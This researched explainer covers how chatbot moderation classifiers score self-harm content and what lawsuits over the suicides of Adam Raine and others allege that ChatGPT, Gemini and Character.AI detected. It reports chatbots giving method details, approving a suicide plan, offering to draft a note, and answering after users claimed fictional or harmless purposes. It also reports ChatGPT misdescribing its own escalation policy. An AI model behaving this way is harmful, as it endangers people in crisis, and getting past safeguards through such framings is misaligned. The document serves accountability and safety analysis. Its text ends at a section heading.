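# Risk signals detected but not acted on in chatbot suicide cases

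## How does a chatbot product detect suicide risk, and what can it do about it?

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini receive messages from people who are thinking about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of a possible suicide plan or intent. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) puts the number at more than 1.2 million people a week.

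Since 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over deaths by suicide. Several complaints, including one against OpenAI by the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, allege that software detected the danger as the conversation continued. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Weighing these claims requires knowing the parts of a chatbot product, because one program often writes the replies while another detects danger.

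### The language model and its written rules

A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. It also includes the user's latest message and as much of the earlier conversation as fits, so a message from an hour ago can change the current reply.

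A model first learns from huge collections of text, and companies then train it further to behave in particular ways. Anthropic describes one method, reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a "reward" for appropriate answers, which makes similar answers more likely. For conversations about suicide, Anthropic bases its standard of a good answer on people's stated preferences and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. This training makes the model likely to give a helpline number when a user mentions suicide, but the finished network has no line of code that looks one up every time, so the model may omit it in an unusual or very long conversation.

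Some companies also publish the behaviour they are training their models towards. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. It asks for a supportive reply even when the danger shows only indirectly, and for advice to seek immediate help when the danger is imminent. On mental health topics the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation". Under that rule, a chat that continues after someone discloses suicidal thoughts may be what OpenAI intended, so any review needs to examine the model's later replies. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), points out that a chatbot which breaks off and displays a crisis number does not necessarily give adequate support by clinical standards.

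A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and gives reasons why the company's models fall short of it. Training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can never cover every situation. Models may also wrongly apply behaviour learned in one setting to another. The Spec covers only the model, and other layers of the product handle monitoring and policy enforcement.

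### The moderation classifier

One of those layers is the moderation classifier, a separate program that scores each message or image for categories such as self-harm but does not write replies. Anthropic describes its own as "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations".

OpenAI offers a classifier to outside developers, and OpenAI's guide to it shows the usual anatomy, though the software inside ChatGPT may differ. For each input the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, three of which concern self-harm:

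- "self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it
- "self-harm/intent" covers a speaker who is harming themselves or means to
- "self-harm/instructions" covers encouragement and advice on how to do it

The score expresses the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category. A score of 0.9 for intent does not mean that the writer has a 90 per cent chance of acting, or is in more danger than someone whose message scored 0.6. The company using the classifier sets a threshold, and the software marks, or "flags", any message that scores above it.

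Suppose a user writes, "I don't think anyone would notice if I weren't here any more." A generic product might handle the message as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. The product sends the message and the earlier conversation to the language model, and a copy of the message to the classifier.
2. The classifier returns 0.62 for self-harm, 0.41 for intent and 0.01 for instructions.
3. The company has set all three thresholds at 0.50, so the software flags the message for self-harm only.
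4. The software stores the flag with the time, the account and the scores.
5. The software looks for a rule that applies to this flag.

If the company's only rule is to show a helpline banner when the intent score passes 0.50, the product does nothing else in response to the score. Unless an engineer has added the classifier's score to the language model's input, the model generates its reply from the conversation alone.

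A flag is a record and doesn't change anything for the user on its own. OpenAI tells developers that when they request scores together with a reply, "the model still generates normally", and that they should treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". If the product displays the reply as the model generates it, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may already have read most of it.

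### From a flag to an intervention

A risk signal is anything in a user's messages, images or pattern of use that indicates danger of suicide. An intervention is anything the product or company does in response. In a mild intervention, the chatbot softens its reply and includes a helpline. Claude's website displays a banner with crisis services when Anthropic's classifier detects that a user may need them. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a model it considers safer. A product can also withhold a reply or stop the chat. A stronger step is escalation, in which the software passes the case to a person or the company contacts a relative, an emergency service or the police.

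Each of these needs its own rule stating which signal triggers it, at what level, and who carries it out. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes different rules for two kinds of risk. When the company detected a user planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Its policy could therefore lead to different outcomes for two risks detected with equal confidence. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support.

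OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult for the company to alert. When automated monitoring detects a possible serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow, and trained reviewers examine the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation. If the user had not enrolled, or the company had no reviewers, the system could detect a concern but this process would alert nobody.

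### False alarms and misses

A classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on a harmless message. In *False positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the company's classifier had flagged a question about the elimination method in algebra as self-harm and violence. A false negative is a failure to flag a message that carries a sign of risk.

Because signs of suicide risk are rare, false positives accumulate. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and warns that the figure may change as its measurements improve. The table applies that rate to a million messages screened by a hypothetical classifier.

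| | Sign of risk present | No sign of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 450 (true positives) | 9,995 (false positives) | 10,445 |
| No flag | 50 (false negatives) | 989,505 (true negatives) | 989,555 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of risky messages that the classifier catches, here 450 of 500, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone, here 99 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 450 of 10,445, or about 4 per cent, so more than nineteen flags in twenty are false alarms.

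Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the company raised it until false positives fell to 500, and sensitivity dropped to 60 per cent as a result, reviewers would see 800 flags, 300 of them correct, and 200 risky messages would go unflagged instead of 50. A company might reasonably use the original, lower threshold to show a banner, which does little harm if shown by mistake, but not to call someone's family. It could also set the threshold badly. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

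Published accuracy figures only partly help in choosing a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On public test data from 2024, OpenAI's moderation tool for developers scored 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. These scores depend on how common each category is in the test data, so they do not show how many flags would be correct in live traffic.

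### Clinical grades of risk

Clinicians need to know how severe a person's suicidal thinking is, not only whether a message concerns suicide. They distinguish passive ideation, a wish to be dead or not to exist without any intention of acting, from active ideation, which is thinking about killing oneself. A plan adds worked-out details. Imminent intent means the person intends to act now or very soon. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview tool, divides ideation into finer levels. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, the most severe level combines a plan that is at least partly worked out with some intent to carry it out.

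The response depends on the grade of risk. For passive ideation, Krishnan and colleagues list direct engagement, a safety plan made with the person, and scheduled follow-up. They call for prompt evaluation and steps to limit access to means once the person is considering a method or has such access. Immediate plans to act are a psychiatric emergency. The invented message about nobody noticing would probably count as passive ideation, and calling the police might do its writer more harm than good.

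Even a careful clinical rating of suicide risk does not reliably predict whether a person will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation, and that most AI systems cannot access a person's history of suicide attempts, the strongest predictor. They quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

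Unlike a clinical grade, a content category such as "self-harm" describes the text, not the person who wrote it. It covers eating disorders as well as suicide, and depictions as well as personal disclosures. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide, so a novelist who is in no danger can trigger it.

Krishnan and colleagues tested how closely moderation scores from OpenAI's developer tool match clinical grading. A psychiatrist on the team sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis into four levels of severity, and the team divided the scores into four bands for comparison. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The best version of the scores reached 0.860 in separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones, against 0.565 for random guessing. Across all four levels it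 averaged only 0.395, against 0.238 for guessing, and it put 69 of the 123 posts from the second-highest level into the top one.

Language models working from a written clinical rubric scored higher, up to 0.562. Part of that lead may be because the same psychiatrist wrote the rubric and assigned the labels. All the posts came from a crisis forum, so the experiment cannot show how well either method finds danger among ordinary messages. Still, it suggests that a general language model can get more information about severity from a message than the moderation scores provide.

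### Three possible knowers

Claims that "the AI knew" can refer to different things. One is system-level detection, in which a classifier's score passes a threshold and the message is flagged. Another is model-level recognition, in which the language model's words or internal activity represent the user as being at risk. Model-level recognition can draw on context that a classifier scoring single messages lacks. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that extend this context by carrying warning signs from earlier chats into later ones.

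A chatbot company's employees may learn of a case by reading a flagged conversation or a complaint. Its servers may also hold a flag that nobody ever opens, and whether the company then knows about the risk is disputed. Under Anthropic's protocol on suicide risk, automated detection brings up a banner, while concerns raised by users or third parties go to an internal procedure for judging how specific and imminent the risk is.

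When one of the three detects danger and nothing changes, the fault may be in how people assembled the product or in the model itself. The company may have written no rule connecting the flag to an intervention, or may have assigned nobody to read the records. Engineers and managers could fix either problem without changing the model. If the model itself represented the danger and still produced a harmful reply, a better connection to the classifier might not be enough, because the fault would be in how the model's representation of the danger affected its reply.

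## What was detected in the case of Adam Raine?

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They filed an amended complaint on 22 October, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported. His case is the best documented of the cases because the complaint quotes his conversations at length and gives figures for how often software flagged them.

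The complaint gives the parents' side of the case. They say they speak from personal knowledge about themselves and "upon information and belief" about everything else, including OpenAI's internal systems. The phrase means that they believe something without having witnessed it. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

### Seven months of conversations

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemistry, Spanish verbs and university admissions, and in October about driving rules for teenagers. Late in the autumn, he began to describe loneliness, anxiety and a lack of feeling after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more, but his parents say it did not suggest that he see a mental health professional.

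The earliest dated disclosure of suicidal thoughts in his parents' account is from December. Adam wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts, but that he found it "calming" to know suicide was possible. ChatGPT answered that he was not alone and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents allege that from January it discussed methods with him in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources.

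On 10 March 2025, Raine asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it used the clinical term "suicidal ideation" in its answer. He also wrote that he had made preparations many times without going through with them. Over the next month, he reported several attempts.

| Date in 2025 | What Adam told or showed ChatGPT | ChatGPT's reply, as his parents describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | A first attempt | Comforted him, then explained more about the method |
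| 24 March | A second attempt, with a photograph of an injury | Expressed sorrow, then advised him on hiding the mark |
| 27 March | A third attempt | Warned that his life might be in danger and suggested medical attention |
| 4 April | Photographs of new injuries | Gave first-aid advice and suggested medical attention |
| 6 and 7 April | A plan for his death, which he called "inevitable" | Responded to the plan with approval |
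| 10 April | Worry that his parents would blame themselves | Offered to help him write them a letter |
| 11 April | A photograph of his preparations | Answered a technical question about them and offered to talk |

His parents count the events of 4 April as a fourth attempt, though Adam played down the injuries. They also quote messages in which he seems to have wanted someone to notice. On 24 March he wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark, but she had said nothing. Three days later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out. His mother found his body a few hours after his last exchange with ChatGPT.

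The parents' dates are not always consistent. They place the conversation about blame and the letter five days before Adam's death in their opening summary, but in the early hours of 10 April, about one day before his death, in their chronology. The time stamps in the full transcripts would show which is right.

### The flag counts

Raine and Raine allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's system, they write, flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored over 50 per cent and 23 over 90 per cent. In a later paragraph they describe all 377 as Adam's own messages. Subtraction gives the rest of the distribution:

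| Score | Flagged messages | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 23 | 6% |
| Over 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| 50% or less | 196 | 52% |
| Total | 377 | 100% |

Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50 per cent and 196 scored 50 per cent or less. If messages were flagged when their scores passed a threshold, that threshold was below 50 per cent for at least one category. The parents do not separate the three self-harm categories that OpenAI's developer tool uses, so a flag could mark a statement of intent or a more general discussion of self-harm. The scores do not measure danger, so the 196 lowest-scoring messages were not necessarily the least urgent.

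About nineteen weeks passed between the start of December and Adam's death. The 23 flags with the highest scores average a little more than one a week over that time, but the parents do not say when those messages came or whether several came in one night. Even if every flag below 90 per cent had been ignored, there would still have been messages to act on.

Adam's 213 mentions of the word "suicide" appeared in at most 213 messages, so at least 164 of the 377 flagged messages did not contain it. A simple search for the word would have missed those messages.

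ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide are harder to interpret, because the total includes replies that name a suicide helpline as well as replies about a method. The family's lawyers later shared with *The Washington Post* an analysis of Adam's account that counted some kinds of reply separately. ChatGPT warned against suicide 74 times and mentioned one particular method 243 times, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

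According to the parents, flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The total of 377 flags over nineteen weeks averages about 20 a week. The early weeks had far fewer, so others probably had well over 20. A steady climb from two or three a week would have had to reach about 37 to produce that total. The highest weeks may have been in March, when Adam reported three attempts, but the parents give no weekly breakdown.

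His use of ChatGPT also grew. His parents write of "a few dozen chats per day" in January and more than 300 a day by April, and elsewhere of more than 300 messages in a single day. If "chats" means messages, he was sending roughly 250 a week in January and 2,100 a week in April. The two or three flags a week early on and the 20 to 40 a week later would then both be about one or two per hundred messages. The number of flags rose roughly tenfold, but the share of his messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. These figures are rough, since the early flag rate is for December and the 300 may have been a peak. Still, one in a hundred is about twenty times the share of all ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimates contain signs of suicidal thinking.

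Apart from these totals, the parents give a score for only one item, the final photograph. They say the Moderation API, OpenAI's classifier for outside developers, rated it at 0 per cent for self-harm. They quote several of Adam's statements of immediate intent, including one that he would act that night, but do not give scores for them. The complaint therefore does not show which of his most urgent messages the software detected.

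The parents also claim, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the Moderation API detects self-harm "with up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is a poor measure of how well a program detects rare events. If 0.05 per cent of messages show signs of risk, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95 per cent accurate.

### Live records or a later test

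The parents write that OpenAI's monitoring systems documented Adam's decline "in real-time" and scored every message and image. Taken literally, this means OpenAI's servers held hundreds of flags about him while he was alive. But the numbers could also have come from a test after his death, since anyone with his transcripts and a developer account could send his messages to the Moderation API one at a time, store the scores and count how many passed 50 or 90 per cent.

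Parts of the complaint are more consistent with scores produced in a later test than with scores ChatGPT logged at the time. The parents cite the Moderation API rather than a ChatGPT log when they give the final photograph's score, and again when they repeat the count of 377 in their claim that the product was defective. They do not identify the classifier's version or say when it produced any score. The word counts require no access to OpenAI's systems, because a text search of the transcripts would produce them.

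Their wording also changes for conversation-level detection, which judges the accumulated evidence across one or more whole conversations. They write that OpenAI's technology "could" perform such an analysis, and that applying it to Adam's conversations "would have revealed" warning signs such as isolation and explicit planning. They are describing what the company could have done, and do not allege that its software ran the analysis.

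The timing supports the same conclusion. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), the first version of the suit, already contained the counts, as the passages Tech Policy Press quoted that August show. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit. A plaintiff normally obtains a company's internal records through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence after a suit is filed.

Adam's father found the ChatGPT conversations while searching his son's iPhone for an explanation, according to a *New York Times* report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In written testimony to the US Senate, Raine (2025) recalled that the family got into the phone about a week after the death and had expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. The family's lawyers later analysed data from the account for *The Washington Post*.

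There is also some evidence of live detection. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that a classifier running in ChatGPT had underestimated some content. Such a classifier would probably have flagged at least some of Adam's messages, given how explicit they were. But no public document connects the number 377 to it. ChatGPT may have used different thresholds or a different version of the classifier, so its count could have been higher or lower.

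The public record does not establish where the scores came from. They more likely came from a later run through the developer tool, given the references to the API and the date of the first complaint. Such a run would show that software OpenAI already offered could detect many of the dangerous messages, but not that anyone at OpenAI, or any program there, had a flag to act on before 11 April. Press coverage has tended to overlook this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported the day after the filing that OpenAI's systems "found 377 messages", with no "allegedly" in the sentence, but that number was in the complaint and the report gives no separate evidence for it.

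The parents also describe records that do not depend on the classifier. They allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from one conversation for use in later ones, had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". The feature saves details during use, so these entries, if they exist, were made while Adam was using ChatGPT. They would show that the product had recorded that he was a minor and that he depended on the chatbot. Both facts are relevant to his safety, although neither is a suicide flag.

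The figures on his habits vary in quality. His parents say he averaged 3.7 hours of use a day in March, often past two in the morning, which anyone could calculate from time stamps. They also say that 67 per cent of his conversations included mental health themes, but that figure depends on who sorted the conversations and what counted as a theme, which they do not explain.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* describes the filing as a general denial, which disputes all the allegations together rather than one at a time. OpenAI's public statement on the case does not mention the flag counts or include alternative figures.

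OpenAI's factual defense relies on parts of the chat history that the parents left out. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy and argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

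The complaint partly supports this. The parents acknowledge that ChatGPT included crisis resources in some replies about methods, made "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" after statements of immediate intent, and advised him to get medical attention after two of the attempts. OpenAI's figure is higher than the 74 warnings in the lawyers' analysis, perhaps because it includes advice to talk to someone he trusted. ChatGPT therefore responded to the danger many times, but with the mildest kind of intervention. The parents allege that no safety device ended a conversation, notified them or made him turn to human help.

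The hundred referrals are also evidence of detection. ChatGPT does not normally recommend a crisis line to someone asking for homework help, so each referral suggests that something in the conversation had made one appropriate. If there were close to 100 referrals, and each answered a different message that the classifier reportedly flagged, about 270 flagged messages received replies without one. Only the transcripts can show how often the same reply contained both a referral and harmful information.

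OpenAI's filing also says Adam told ChatGPT that for several years before he used it, he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts. His parents' complaint supports this, quoting him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. This history counts against any claim that ChatGPT first gave him the idea, but it doesn't settle whether the replies made him more likely to act. OpenAI takes the history from Adam's messages to ChatGPT, so the messages that help its case on causation were also risk signals in the conversation.

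OpenAI adds that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. His parents quote him telling ChatGPT on 22 March that it was the only one who knew of his attempts. These statements can both be true if he asked for help without mentioning an attempt, or if he approached people later. Both are his own accounts to a chatbot, so they don't prove what he said to anyone else. OpenAI also says he had found information about suicide from other sources, including a website and another AI platform.

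Davies (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* that OpenAI also cites its rules for users, arguing that Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. In the passage Futurism quotes, the company attributes the harm, to the extent that it has any cause, to his "misuse" of the product.

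The complaint describes one such bypass on 21 March. ChatGPT at first resisted a question about a method and gave crisis resources, but it answered after Adam said he was building a character. The parents quote an earlier reply from the same exchange, in which ChatGPT had offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". On their account, ChatGPT supplied the excuse that got him past its safeguard, eleven days after he had told it about his suicidal thoughts.

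OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) accuses the parents of quoting "selective portions of his chats that require more context". Two passages in the amended complaint partly support this. For the exchange of 21 March, the parents quote ChatGPT's harmful answer but replace the safer reply before it with "[Initially resists, providing crisis resources]". Their chronology also cuts ChatGPT's last message short after words that present Adam's wish to die as understandable. Much later in the complaint, they quote more of that message, including a request that he talk "before you lean into anything final". The longer quotation changes how a reader would understand the message's purpose, but it does not make the earlier words harmless, and its ellipses leave open whether ChatGPT also gave a helpline number.

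### The family's reply

The family's lawyers did not accept that the missing context changes the case. J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, and that ChatGPT had "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". His colleague Jay Edelson said that OpenAI had ignored the evidence about how it tested the model and changed its rules on self-harm, and that it had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". Edelson said that in those hours ChatGPT gave Adam a pep talk and then offered to write a suicide note, but the complaint dates the offer at least a day earlier. The final exchange about the photograph did happen in the last hours, and the number of earlier referrals does not explain it.

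Outsiders have had little way to check either side's account. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. Ten days later, *The Washington Post* wrote that the full conversations in this and the related cases were not public and that none of the cases had reached trial (passage reproduced on the blog kipcurrierethics, 2025). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that in late 2026 the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

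## Do other death cases show the same pattern?

Other families describe much the same sequence as Adam Raine's parents: a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot responded to them, and the conversation continued. The Raines give a count of flags as evidence that the risk was detected, while most of the other families rely on the chatbot's replies.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, four of which concerned people who had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI told CNN, in a story that KTVZ carried, that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. All four people had died before an early October update that, OpenAI said, made ChatGPT's default model better at recognising distress.

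### Flags from the software

Besides the Raines, one father, Joel Gavalas, reportedly alleges that a company's software flagged a particular account. He sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who used its Gemini chatbot. He reportedly alleges that the flags were labeled "sensitive query" and that no self-harm safeguard or human reviewer stepped in. Google has responded that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. A "sensitive query" could concern many subjects, so the flags alone would not show that the software had detected a risk of suicide.

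The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the plaintiffs in the seven November suits, asserts that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review but "chose not to activate these safeguards". Its summary of the cases gives no score, flag count or log entry for any of the four people who died.

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation software in general terms but cites no score for any of Alice's messages. Carrier argues from the software's general design that it should have reacted to them.

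A family that sees no alert can't tell whether the classifier missed a message or flagged it and nothing further happened. The lack of figures is also weak evidence of how these users' messages would have scored. If the Raines' lawyers got their count by running the transcripts through OpenAI's developer tool, other families could do the same with their own transcripts.

### Replies that suggest recognition

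Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, talked with ChatGPT about anxiety, his gender identity and suicidal thoughts. His mother's lawyers say that in his last weeks, ChatGPT gave him detailed information about a suicide method. He also asked what would lead OpenAI's "human review" system to report a chat. ChatGPT answered that escalation to the authorities was "rare and usually only for imminent plans with specifics".

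On 3 August 2025, hours before his death, Enneking told ChatGPT that his preparations were complete and counted down the remaining steps. The lawyers say he was relying on ChatGPT's earlier answer and waited for hours for help to come. The order of the messages fits that explanation, but the lawyers are inferring his motive.

Later accounts make ChatGPT's answer sound firmer than it was. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that ChatGPT said it "would escalate his suicidal thoughts to authorities" if Enneking gave specific, imminent plans. The words the lawyers quote describe what usually happens, without promising that it will. The difference may not have mattered to Enneking, since he now had a description of the kind of message that might bring help.

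ChatGPT's answer was probably wrong as well. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* states that there was no human review system. OpenAI, however, said on 26 August 2025 that it had human reviewers for threats to other people but, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, was "currently not referring self-harm cases" to the police. If the same policy applied three weeks earlier, no message about suicide, however specific, would have led OpenAI to call the police. ChatGPT's answer about suicide resembles the company's rule for threats to others.

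The lawyers also say ChatGPT affirmed Enneking's feeling that suicide was the only way out. If so, its replies addressed the danger directly. Their summary leaves out ChatGPT's replies to the countdown, which would be the best evidence of what the model detected that day.

Alice Carrier's conversations give a longer record. She was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder. Her mother quotes or describes exchanges from sixteen months:

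| Date | What Alice told ChatGPT | ChatGPT's reply, as her mother describes it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, then said she wanted to die | Suggested a trusted person, a helpline, therapy and a safety plan, then emergency services |
| January 2025 | Said she wanted to hurt herself | Encouraged her to seek human contact |
| 1 June 2025 | Said she was considering ways to kill herself | Offered to be the "person" who sat with her |
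| 1 July 2025 | Reported a breakdown and said she wanted to attempt suicide again | Gave a crisis number, but kept inviting her to go on talking |
| 2 July 2025 | Described the conflict with her partner in a final conversation | Criticised the partner and did not direct her to anyone else |

During Alice's last conversations about suicide, ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, and she refused, saying that such services call the police or hang up. It agreed that calling one could feel dangerous and wrote, "So I'm not going to push that. Not tonight." At another point it wrote, "But I can't help you die. I won't help you die." That reply is hard to explain unless the model had represented the conversation as being about her suicide. Yet when she wrote that she had no way out, it replied that in her position it would probably feel the same.

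Her mother's legal claims are inconsistent on this point. She alleges that conflicting instructions in the product "suppressed or prevented recognition of suicide planning", but the replies she quotes are evidence that the model did recognise it. She also writes that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened, although giving a crisis number is a mild intervention. Elsewhere she accepts that some replies were appropriate "on the surface" and argues that so many disclosures should have brought in a human.

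She counts about 41 expressions of suicidal thoughts between January 2024 and July 2025, or a little over two a month. The earliest she describes is from March 2024. She does not explain how she counted, so the figure is not comparable with the Raines' 213 mentions, which are a count of how often a word appears.

Carrier blames the change in ChatGPT's replies on updates to GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time. The dates only partly support this. GPT-4o had been Alice's default model since May 2024, and by her mother's account it still answered well that year and in January 2025. OpenAI withdrew one especially agreeable update about a week after releasing it in April 2025, before the worst replies, though Carrier says other updates followed. By then, ChatGPT could also draw on more than a year of Alice's disclosures through its memory feature, so more had changed than the model's version.

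ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a general statement that OpenAI made before her suit. The company said it had trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, and it acknowledged "moments where our systems did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, died on 25 July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted much of the night. He told it repeatedly that he had the means with him and had left a note. One of its replies, "I'm not here to stop you", directly acknowledged his intent.

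His case has better outside evidence than most, because CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of the messages. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son’s Suicide* (2025), the review found that ChatGPT repeatedly reinforced his suicidal thoughts and offered a crisis hotline number only late in the exchange. The lawyers' summary omits the hotline number and contrasts ChatGPT's replies with advice to seek help. With the number included, the failure looks different, because ChatGPT could give a suitable response but did so only after hours of harmful ones.

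Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia, had told ChatGPT about depression and suicidal thoughts. On 1 June 2025 he asked about a method, and ChatGPT answered only after he gave a harmless reason for the question. Later in the same chat he asked for related information, and when ChatGPT prompted him to explain, he named the method again. He died that night or early the next day; Tech Justice Law gives the date as 2 June.

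The hesitation suggests that the model had detected a possible danger. His explanation then seems to have outweighed both the question and his earlier disclosures, much as a fictional character did in Raine's case. The lawyers write that his last message triggered no alert, but his family could know only that no alert reached them. Lacey had deleted most of his conversations, so his relatives have less evidence than the Raines or Kristie Carrier. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes human reviewers who examine rare, serious cases on those accounts.

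The automatic titles of these chats have become evidence too. Shamblin's last conversation was titled "Casual Conversation", Lacey's was "Joking and Support", and one of Alice Carrier's was "Trying Again Together". Carrier's mother presents that title as a sign of the product's indifference, though it does reflect the subject of another attempt. The other two titles give no hint of danger, but if ChatGPT generates a title from the opening messages, a chat that began lightly could keep a harmless title however it ended.

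Austin Gordon died in 2025, aged 40. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* reports that his former partner was concerned he had become emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026, and her complaint reportedly quotes ChatGPT's replies about his death, including a "suicide lullaby" based on the children's book *Goodnight Moon*. Such a reply would suggest that the model had detected the subject of the conversation. Only the full exchange can show whether ChatGPT also directed him to help.

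The pattern is older than GPT-4o's 2025 updates and extends beyond OpenAI. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies. The ABA Journal quotes screenshots from her suit in which a character asked him, "Have you actually been considering suicide?" Clinicians also ask that question directly, so it was a reasonable reply if something useful followed. His parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law say that no meaningful safeguard activated and that the character kept returning to the subject.

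The parents of Juliana Peralta, a thirteen-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, make a similar claim against Character Technologies. They allege that she told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept her talking without directing her to help. After Garcia testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, the company said it was "saddened by their losses" (Fortune, 2025), but it did not say in that statement what its software had detected. That is unlikely to come out at trial, because Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle both families' suits in January 2026.

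### Deaths with no sign of detection

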